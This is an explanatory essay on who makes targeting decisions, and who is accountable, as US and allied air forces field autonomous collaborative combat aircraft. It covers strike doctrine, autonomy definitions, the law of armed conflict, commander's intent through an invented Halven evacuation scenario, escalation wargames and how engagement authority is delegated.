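# Human Judgement and Accountability for Autonomous Strike Aircraft

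## What strike aircraft do, and which tasks machines now perform

A strike aircraft is a military aircraft that attacks targets, usually on the ground or at sea, with bombs or missiles. For most of the history of air warfare, the people aboard flew the aircraft, looked for the target and released the weapon. Remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper moved the crew to a ground station but left their jobs much as they were. A pilot flies the aircraft over a data link and fires its weapons, while a sensor operator works the camera and holds a laser on the target. Several air forces are now testing jets flown by onboard software, which works out the manoeuvres while a person in another cockpit or on the ground gives general orders. Armed forces therefore have to decide which decisions people still make, how early they make them, and who is accountable when an attack goes wrong.

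### The steps of a strike

US joint doctrine divides an attack on a single target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Target" and "engage" each combine two very different acts, so it is clearer to count eight steps: find, fix, track, identify, decide, release, guide and assess. Machines took over some of these steps decades ago.

Finding means noticing that something is there. Crews did it by eye and later by radar, and intelligence staff did much of it before take-off by studying photographs and intercepted signals. Software now does a good deal of the staff work. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify about a thousand targets. That figure comes from the Washington Post, as cited in Glavcom's Ukrainian news report *ШІ отримує більше свободи*.

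Fixing a target means locating it precisely enough to aim at it, and tracking it means updating that position as it moves. Navigators once fixed targets using bearings and ranges. Satellite navigation and targeting pods now calculate the position, and fighter radars have tracked several aircraft at once since the 1970s. More recently, aircraft have begun to manoeuvre by themselves to reach what they are tracking. The X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests AI pilots, has intercepted a T-38 trainer this way using an infrared search pod, according to the defence site TWZ. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (September 2026) reports that such systems routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range and that combat beyond visual range is the next step.

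Identifying an object is harder than detecting it, because a radar return or a warm shape on a screen might be a bomber or an airliner, an ammunition lorry or a bread van. Crews interrogated the other aircraft's transponder, studied the camera picture, or asked a controller who had other information. Recognition software now compares the sensor picture with known examples and returns a label, often with a score. A high score means the object looks like a certain type of vehicle, but it doesn't show what the vehicle is carrying or whether the people inside are trying to surrender.

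A pilot or commander then decides whether to attack, weighing the target against the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders stating when, where, against whom and with what limits force may be used. Official American statements reserve this decision for people. However, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The chapter does not authorise anyone to field such systems, but it shows that the people who write doctrine no longer assume the decision will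 always be made by a human.

Pilots used to release a weapon by pressing a button, and a computer then did most of what followed, checking range and speed and passing target data to the missile. On the new American jets, only a human operator decides to release a weapon, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), an Air Force press release. In the same document, a general explains that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible, but how much the pilot decides depends on how wide the parameters are. An order to fire at a specific aircraft once it is in range leaves the choice of target with the pilot, while an order to fire at hostile aircraft in an area for the next ten minutes leaves much of that choice to the software.

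Machines have controlled weapon guidance longer than any other task. Earlier crews steered bombs by radio or kept a laser on the target until impact. The AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, can take updates from the launching aircraft for part of its flight, then switches on its own radar and steers itself for the last seconds.

The last step is assessment. Crews flew past the target or watched the video, and analysts compared photographs from before and after the attack. Software can compare the images faster, but a person still has to judge whether the attack achieved its purpose and whether a second one is worth the risk.

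### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The usual definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This wording comes from the original 2012 directive, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the 2023 revision kept the definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can monitor it and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

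Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars when they switch on, is autonomous because no person selects the radar it hits. An AIM-120 missile fired at an aircraft that a pilot selected is semi-autonomous, although nobody steers it. A warship's close-in gun is operator-supervised when it shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to stop it.

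The phrase "target groups" is ambiguous. A pilot who marks four aircraft on a screen has selected a group. It is less clear whether a pilot who orders an attack on every enemy fighter in a given volume of airspace has also selected one, because software must then work out which objects belong to the group, and that is most of what selecting a target involves. The second order is much closer to using an autonomous weapon, whatever the aircraft is called.

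Public debate mostly uses a different pair of terms. A person "in the loop" must act before each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches and can interrupt. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary from before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Defense Department policy and that no American rule required it. According to Bloomberg, the 2026 targeting doctrine now uses the phrase, describing current practice as "human in the loop" systems in which a human initiates actions. That description leaves open whether the human initiates the individual shot, the search that leads to it, or the whole mission.

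Both labels assign a person one position relative to the whole aircraft, but autonomy belongs to individual functions. An aircraft can take off, navigate and land by itself while a person selects every target, and a pilot can hand-fly a fighter that carries a missile able to choose among the targets it encounters. Directive 3000.09 also treats autonomy by function. It covers autonomous functions in crewed armed aircraft, and guided munitions capable of automated target selection, but excludes unarmed aircraft no matter how autonomously they fly.

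News coverage seldom keeps to the distinction. The October 2026 headline *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes how a third American jet flew, but not who would choose its targets. AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* calls the same aircraft autonomous in its headline and semi-autonomous in its first sentence. In July 2026, the legal forum Just Security complained that writers routinely conflate the narrower terms as well, and warned that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

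### Collaborative combat aircraft in late 2026

A collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, is an uncrewed jet that works with crewed fighters and uses onboard software to carry out tactical orders. The US Air Force is buying two types. General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury in October 2025, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The Y marks a prototype, so production aircraft drop it. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026. Each aircraft costs about $20 million before mission equipment, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*.

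The Air Force intends to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032, within an eventual fleet of 1,000. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* also gives a total of 1,000, but counts 500 CCAs and 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper family of drones for reconnaissance and strike. Neither total is assured. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027, but in early December 2026 Congress was still funding the government under a stopgap that held spending near the previous year's level.

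General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told reporters in September 2026 that the first batch of CCAs is for air-to-air combat, so these are not strike aircraft in the older sense. Asked whether the next batch should attack ground targets, he said "Maybe, maybe not". Anduril has already checked how air-to-ground munitions fit on the Fury. The Massed Modular Aircraft may raise the hardest questions about civilians sooner than the CCAs do, because it is meant to succeed the MQ-9, which Wilsbach told Congress carried out far more strikes than any other platform in the American campaign against Iran. The Air Force wants the first 100 Massed Modular Aircraft by 2029.

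Both CCA types use two layers of software. Flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits, while mission autonomy software turns an order such as "patrol here" into headings, speeds and manoeuvres. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines how the layers connect, so that one company can supply the aircraft and another the mission autonomy software. *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the two software suppliers, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, had begun semi-autonomous flights on the two jets. In one flight, the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours on Collins software. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* (Taylor) reports that an operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console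 and then sent mission-level commands.

The Air Force's main argument for the split is speed. DVIDS's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* (2026) explains that engineers can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. This is awkward for the people in command, because the layer that governs how the aircraft behaves in a fight is also the easiest to change. A pilot who learned in spring what a Fury does with a given order may be working with different software by autumn.

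CCAs were flying before fighter pilots commanded them in flight. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in for a CCA (FlightGlobal, *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*). In another test, announced in February 2026, the MQ-20 flew to waypoints, held patrol patterns and made simulated attacks on airborne threats at an F-22 pilot's command (Air Force Times, *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise*, 2026). CCAs flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but those fighters did not control them, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026).

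In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a single YFQ-44A, and the drone's own software interpreted them and carried them out in real time, through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Airforce Technology noted that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or tasks, or give details of the autonomy software. The test shows that the link and the translation of orders work with one pilot and one drone, but outsiders cannot judge how well the aircraft did what the pilot meant.

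Machines are also beginning to do some of the planning that comes before such orders. In September 2026, General Atomics and a US Navy strike-planning office used an MQ-20 to demonstrate autonomous mission planning for a simulated battle (Seapower Magazine, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle*, 2026).

CCAs have released real missiles twice in tests that the Air Force has made public. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a digital target, which existed only as data (Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). These tests are good evidence that the aircraft can carry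 the missile, pass it data and release it on command. Because the testers supplied the targets and digital targets leave no damage, the tests provide no evidence that the aircraft can identify a target or assess damage.

Much else remains to be tested. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists tactical autonomy, flight control and weapons authorisation as separate functions that each need their own tests, along with electronic interference and lost communications. Lost communications bear directly on the Air Force's promise that a human operator keeps command at all times. A jet that may fire only on a human order cannot fire when the link is down, which gives an enemy a strong reason to cut it. Commanders will then feel pressure to give permission to fire in advance.

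Other countries are at a similar stage, and Turkey is ahead in one respect. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that Turkey's Kizilelma, a fighter-like drone, has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, and that Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has fired an AIM-120. Both aircraft fired missiles before the Vengeance did. The American programme stands out for its planned numbers, with Anduril alone aiming to build 150 aircraft a year.

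### The basic law of targeting

An attack must satisfy the law of armed conflict whether people or machines perform the steps. The fullest statement of the law's targeting rules is Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who surrender, or who are too badly wounded to continue, are also protected. An object is military only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sensors can identify an object's nature and location reasonably well. Its purpose and use are harder to determine,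 because a school occupied by soldiers can look the same from the air as one full of children. Distinction is usually simpler in air-to-air combat because civilians do not fly in fighter aircraft, though airliners use the same airspace.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the treaty does not say how to weigh one against the other. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Software can help estimate civilian harm, for example by predicting how far a blast will reach and how many people are likely to be inside a building. Military advantage depends on the purpose of the operation. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage before an enemy column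 crosses it and almost none once it has crossed, though the bridge looks the same.

Precautions in attack put the other two rules into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change. The protocol assigns the verification duty to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. The duty to cancel is the hardest to reconcile with a self-directing aircraft. If an hour passes between the last human check and the weapon's release, someone must be able to see any change and recall the aircraft, or must already have given it conditions for stopping that cover that change.

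### Five tasks for people

A pilot who finds, identifies and attacks a target within a few minutes makes most of these judgements together, with the target in view. When an aircraft searches by itself, people make these judgements separately, and most of them earlier. Suppose the F-22 pilot and the single Fury from the October test were on a combat mission. Before take-off, a commander would have to set the purpose of the attack in terms that still make sense when the situation no longer matches the plan. Someone with the power to authorise the attack would have to do so, and make clear whether the pilot may approve a new target or must ask. Planners would limit the risk by deciding where the Fury may go, what it may carry, and how often it may misidentify what it sees. The pilot would supervise the Fury while flying the F-22. If the missile hit an airliner, investigators would have to find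 out which of these people made the mistake, or whether the fault lay in software that none of them wrote, and somebody would then have to answer for the result.

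## Setting the purpose of an attack

Governments go to war for political ends, such as holding a border, protecting an ally or forcing an enemy to negotiate. An aircraft cannot do any of these things directly. After a minister sets the aim, people restate it several times, each time more narrowly, until software can execute it. Each restatement drops some of the reasons for the attack. This does less harm when a pilot carries out the attack, because a pilot can often work out the missing reasons.

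### Commander's intent

Armed forces have long tried to give subordinates the reasons for their orders. A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when circumstances change. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian version, which covers purpose, method and end state. Commander's intent is part of mission command, a style of leadership in which the commander states what to achieve and leaves subordinates to decide how. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army.

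In US Marine doctrine, commanders state their intent so that subordinates can use their judgement and depart from the original plan when something unforeseen happens, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*. Intent is hard to write well. The US Army's 1993 manual called for a concise statement that people two levels below the commander would understand. But Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, complained that company commanders were issuing lengthy guidance under that heading, which made it hard to tell the intent from the plan.

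FlightGlobal reported that the US Air Force rewrote its basic doctrine in 2021 to emphasise intent because it expects enemies to disrupt communications. A pilot who loses contact with headquarters can still act on the purpose of the mission, but an uncrewed jet is limited to what people gave it before the link failed.

### An invented order

The following example is invented. An allied government is losing control of a province, and many wounded people are stranded in a town there called Halven. Enemy forces have mobile air-defence launchers in the valley north of the town. A pilot in a crewed fighter leads four uncrewed jets, and receives this order:

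> Transport aircraft will start flying the wounded out of Halven at 0600. Before then, make sure no enemy launcher in the valley can fire on them. Use the four uncrewed jets to search and attack, and keep your own aircraft out of range. I want the air corridor safe for twelve hours and the town undamaged, because we will need the townspeople's help next week.

The national objective behind this order is to keep the allied government in power. The commander ruled out other ways of pursuing that objective, such as negotiating a safe road out of Halven, before the order reached the pilot. The pilot can't reopen that choice, but can see from the order what the attack is for.

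The rules of engagement specify who may approve a target, permit attacks on enemy air-defence forces in the valley, and forbid attacks on medical sites. They permit an attack on a launcher whether or not destroying it would help the evacuation.

Planners then turn "air-defence forces" into target categories that recognition software can use, in this case three models of launcher. These categories include launchers that have run out of missiles or whose crews have fled, but exclude a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile, who could also bring down a transport. Finally, the planners set the mission parameters. The jets are in effect instructed to search a given area between 0430 and 0545, attack any vehicle that matches a launcher category above a set score, and stay 300 metres away from every site on the protected list. The instruction no longer includes the transports, the wounded or the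 people whose help the commander will need next week.

Narrowing the purpose of an attack to an exact instruction is useful because lawyers and testers can check it far more easily than a general aim, and because a jet with a fixed search area can't pursue targets outside it. But an exact instruction causes problems when the situation changes.

### When the instruction and the purpose diverge

At 0450 the pilot hears on the radio that local commanders may have agreed a ceasefire from 0500. If the rumour is true, the transports could fly safely without an attack, and an attack might wreck the ceasefire. If it is false, or an enemy trick, waiting would leave the launchers in place when the transports arrive. A pilot who knows the purpose might ask headquarters about the rumour, have the jets keep watching the launchers, and attack at 0540 if no answer comes. The instruction contains nothing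 about ceasefires, so the jets will attack the first launcher they find unless the pilot calls them off.

Suppose an enemy crew parks a launcher in the yard of a clinic. If the clinic is on the protected list, the jets leave the launcher alone and the transports fly into its range. The mission fails even though the jets followed their instruction exactly. The pilot could solve this by asking the commander to hold the transports on the ground, but the jets' parameters did not include that option. If the clinic opened two days ago in a school gymnasium, it may not be on the list, in which case the jets will attack. The launcher may even be out of missiles, and its crew may have driven there to have their wounded treated.

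Planners can add more conditions, such as having the jets stop if headquarters sends a ceasefire code. That would cover an official ceasefire but not a rumour of one. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, names three difficulties in getting machines to follow abstract rules such as the laws of war: the rules differ widely in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires "global reasoning". The gymnasium illustrates the last two. Whether it counts as a medical site depends on what people are doing inside, and the evidence might be a radio message, a painted sheet on the roof or a queue at the door.

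A human subordinate can also refuse. If fog closes the airfield until the afternoon, a pilot can tell the commander that a dawn attack no longer makes sense. Some pilots carry out pointless orders anyway, and others misread the commander's intent and depart from a sound plan. But by explaining the intent, the commander has at least given them a way to notice when an order no longer serves it.

Hepworth and colleagues use an earlier assessment to tabulate which principles of mission command a machine could meet. Competence and risk acceptance get a "yes", mutual trust gets a "no", and shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative get "yes and no". The "yes" for risk acceptance looks too generous. Software can calculate the chance of losing a jet, but deciding whether to accept that chance means judging what the mission is worth, which again raises the question of purpose.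 The table also weakens their larger proposal to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They are right that nobody can continuously control an aircraft whose link an enemy is jamming, but their alternative relies on the machine acting within the commander's intent, which they rate only "yes and no".

Annett and Giordano (2025) write in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". That judgement is more than a year old, and a current language model given the Halven order might well work out that a fogbound airfield removes the reason for haste. The published tests of collaborative combat aircraft don't show whether mission software can do this in flight. Even if it can, the commander may not want the software to act on its inference, because a jet allowed to abandon attacks it judges pointless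 might also abandon a necessary one.

Two proposals would have people decide more beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests "advance control directives", which people write before an autonomous system deploys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and would turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into clauses that software executes after a legal officer has reviewed them. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. When an aircraft is out of contact, its authority would lapse at limits set in the mission plan. This would help at Halven, because the jets would eventually stop attacking. The scheme is also meant to apply the commander's judgement to each engagement at machine speed, but the commander would have made that judgement before take-off, about the situation expected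 then.

American diplomats have argued at the UN weapons talks that the key issue is whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" (Miller 2021, *Command Responsibility*). By that standard, an attack on the gymnasium would be a failure even if every component worked as designed.

### Why the law needs a purpose

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage. Planners need to know the purpose of an attack to estimate the advantage, though not to estimate the harm, because the military value of destroying a launcher depends entirely on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

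Suppose that bombing the launcher in the clinic yard would probably kill two patients. If the launcher can hit transports that take off at 0600 with forty wounded aboard, a reasonable commander could conclude that the deaths would not be excessive, though another might disagree. If fog has grounded the transports until the afternoon and the launcher will probably have moved by then, the attack would bring almost no advantage for the same two deaths, even though the jet's camera would show the same scene.

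The aim must also be military. Protocol I refers to a "concrete and direct military advantage", so a government can't offset civilian deaths with the political benefit of looking resolute before peace talks. The relevant purpose is much closer to the commander's than to the minister's. It can still extend beyond a single strike, because Britain, Germany and several other states declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess the advantage expected from an attack as a whole. Someone therefore has to know how attacking this launcher fits into the rest of the operation.

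The launcher in the clinic's yard is a military object, but the clinic keeps its own protection unless the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical role. Even then, an attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, allow time for the misuse to end. An instruction to stay 300 metres away from the clinic avoids this difficulty but leaves the launcher in place.

If a commander assigned each launcher a fixed advantage value in advance, for software to compare with its estimate of civilian harm, the value would be out of date as soon as the fog came in. Annett and Giordano hold that only human reasoning can assess proportionality. The legal argument for human judgement doesn't need so strong a claim, because even software that weighed harm against advantage perfectly would need a person to tell it the operation's purpose and any changes to it. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility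 in Machine Age Warfare* that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, but doesn't require the weapon to have intentions.

Crewed operations fail in this way too. In 2026 an American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, most of them students, as Marijan recounts in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence that did not reflect the school's long-standing civilian status, according to *Measure what the machine does not what it means*. Destroying the school did nothing to serve the purpose of the wider campaign, however good that purpose was. An autonomous jet relying on the same intelligence would have no better basis for detecting the error, and might leave people less time to question the target.

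### Whether uncrewed aircraft make force too easy to choose

The aircraft can also influence leaders' decisions about whether to use force at all. A dead or captured pilot can reduce public support for a leader or draw a country into a larger war. Uncrewed aircraft lower these risks, so critics expect leaders to attack more often and for weaker reasons. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that leaders may start preventive wars "not because they must but because they can".

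Some survey evidence supports this. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked experts and members of the public about using force with drones in three scenarios (*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*). Almost 70 percent were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*.

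Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands an Air Force reserve squadron, accepts that drones make leaders readier to use force, but argues that they also make it easier to stop. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

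Few real incidents allow a comparison between the downing of a drone and that of a crewed aircraft, and those that do differ in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran an experiment. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a planning staff that advised a senior American commander. Each team had 30 minutes to respond to the same crisis, in which the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

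None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams instead proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. The consensus on one drone team was "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, the drone teams did not treat the loss as trivial, and most worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks.

Seven games is a small sample. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, random assignment would have placed exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one. The results also don't show whether teams were reacting to the presence of a crew or to the four deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses,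 from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The officers favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

These results apply only partly to Halven. They show how a country reacts when it loses an unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft, whereas at Halven the uncrewed jets do the shooting and the enemy loses soldiers. The officers surveyed might have chosen very differently if a foreign drone had killed an American missile crew.

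In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, published a wargame set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had autonomous systems. According to a summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, China followed its AI's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths, and China answered with a full missile attack on the allied fleets.

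Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage", and that it became a different game once people had died. RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when humans made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and humans were exposed to fire. A single game without a comparison version can't establish that, but it does show one way restraint can fail. China's players may have thought attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft would have few consequences, but the attacks accumulated until the other side hit something with people inside. Lin-Greenberg's theory allows for this because it predicts stronger responses once repeated losses start to weaken a force.

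Lin-Greenberg extended the argument in a 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, using wargames, surveys, archives and case studies. It predicts "more but milder conflicts", a phrase quoted in the Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*. The book's publisher says the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued. Lin-Greenberg is more cautious, describing the trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic" in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. He also leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

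Researchers have begun to run experiments that vary a weapon's level of autonomy, so far mostly by questioning the public. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative American sample to measure how autonomy affects support for force, trust in the system and blame for civilian deaths. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, criticises earlier research for relying on American respondents and "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Public opinion affects what leaders think they can get away with, but it is a poor guide to what a commander would do on hearing a rumour of a ceasefire.

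Both sides of this debate can be right, because uncrewed aircraft can make a first attack more likely and a large war after it less likely. Total harm could rise or fall, depending on how many more attacks there are and how much milder they become. The experiments don't measure total harm, and they judge mildness mostly from the viewpoint of the states involved, rather than that of people such as families near the Halven clinic, who gain nothing when the attacker risks no pilot.

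Lucas Schleusener, reviewing the book for the Center for International Policy, wants the authority for semi-autonomous lethal force to expire every two years unless Congress votes to renew it. Legislators would then have to say regularly what the force is for. The votes would check the policy but hardly a single campaign, which could begin and end between them.

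## Deciding who may authorise an attack

A legislature can permit a war and a minister can set its aim, but someone much further down the chain of command has to approve each attack. Engagement authority is the power, held by a named person or post, to give that approval. With a crewed aircraft, the holder can often wait until the target appears and then approve the attack by radio, or leave the choice to the crew. An uncrewed jet may be out of contact at that moment, so the holder has to decide much more before take-off, including what the jet does if it receives no reply.

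### How authority reaches a pilot

*JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine for countering aircraft and missiles, separates three powers. Identification authority is the power to label an unknown aircraft as friendly or hostile. Commit authority lets a headquarters prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept. Only engagement authority includes the power to approve the shot. A senior commander can therefore let junior headquarters move fighters while keeping the decision to shoot, which makes it less likely that a junior officer will escalate the war by mistake.

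The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, holds engagement authority and delegates it further down for some targets than for others. Small air-defence units may usually decide for themselves to fire on cruise missiles and drones, but the decision to shoot down enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher. This is probably because a cruise missile leaves very little time to respond and has nobody aboard, while an aircraft on radar may turn out to be friendly or carrying passengers.

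Commanders approve many ground targets before take-off and list them in the day's orders. For targets that appear later, the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* recommends giving authority to approve the attack to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. A controller in a radar aircraft or on the ground may then clear the crew to attack. The operations centre can also delegate its authority to the crew and set criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. Some sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint force commander.

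Crews often have more freedom against air defences. Commanders normally write rules that let crews attack launchers they come across, a practice that the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) calls opportune suppression. A fighter crew over the Halven valley might have had such permission before takeoff. Advance permission is therefore not new, but the crew would have applied it with the launcher in view.

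Someone also has to identify the target. Positive identification relies on direct evidence, such as a visual sighting, a coded transponder reply or the target's radar emissions. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Controllers presume that an aircraft keeping to an agreed corridor is friendly, and may presume that one breaking the rules is hostile. This carries a higher risk of killing the wrong people, and *JP 3-01* leaves the commander to decide whether to accept that risk, for example when many cruise missiles are arriving. Some ships and Patriot missile batteries can identify targets automatically. *JP 3-01* allows this but cautions that it can lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians.

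Commanders set the general level of permission to fire with weapons control orders, which cover a particular area and time. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including aircraft they cannot identify. These orders apply to targets in the air, but the Halven instruction to attack vehicles that match three launcher models resembles weapons tight.

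Commanders also need orders for stopping an attack. After "cease fire", missiles already in the air may continue to their targets. The emergency order, "hold fire", requires units to stop those missiles too if they can.

### What changes when the subordinate is software

Under American doctrine, when one person temporarily transfers authority to another, both of them and their subordinates must acknowledge the transfer. A pilot who receives criteria for releasing a weapon can reply that they make no sense or that cloud makes them impossible to meet, but an autonomous aircraft's acknowledgement confirms only that the data arrived. The authority stays with the person who wrote the permission, who has in effect approved every attack that fits it.

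Some routines that work for pilots do not suit uncrewed aircraft. American forces generally pass weapons control orders by voice and text chat rather than by data link. A pilot who hears "weapons hold" can comply at once. For an uncrewed jet, someone has to convert the order into a setting, and the jet could keep operating under the old order until they do.

Self-defence is a harder case, because crews may fire in self-defence even under weapons hold. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement, although crews may need separate permission to defend others. The exception makes sense when there are people to protect. An uncrewed jet that fired back at a launcher would be protecting about $20 million of equipment, and its software would have to select the target. If planners copied the rule into the software unchanged, they would create an autonomous weapon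 without anyone having decided to build one.

So far, a person has approved each shot. In the July 2026 test of the YFQ-44A, software found the digital target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, and then a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. The Air Force promised in its press release on the test to leave weapon release to a human operator, but it may not be able to keep that promise in a large war. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

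Written permission for a jet to attack needs at least five limits: which types of target it may attack, where, between what times, how many times, and when it must request approval again. Drafts at the UN weapons talks contain similar limits. The limit on the number of attacks is easy to overlook. If the recognition software mistakes one kind of farm lorry for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with every such lorry in the area. With a limit of one attack before a person looks at the result, the jet could attack only one lorry before someone had a chance to notice the mistake.

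### Permissions for the Halven mission

In the Halven example, planners instructed the jets to attack any vehicle that scored high enough as a launcher. Suppose the commander withdraws that instruction, keeps some decisions and gives others to the pilot.

| Function | Who decides | When | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the valley | Commander | Before take-off, for 0430 to 0545 | The jets leave at 0545 |
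| Identify a vehicle as one of the three launcher models | Pilot, after the software suggests a label | During the search | The jet keeps watching and the vehicle counts as unidentified |
| Attack an identified launcher in open ground | Pilot | At each launcher; approval lasts five minutes | No attack |
| Attack the same launcher again | Pilot, once only | After looking at the damage | No second attack |
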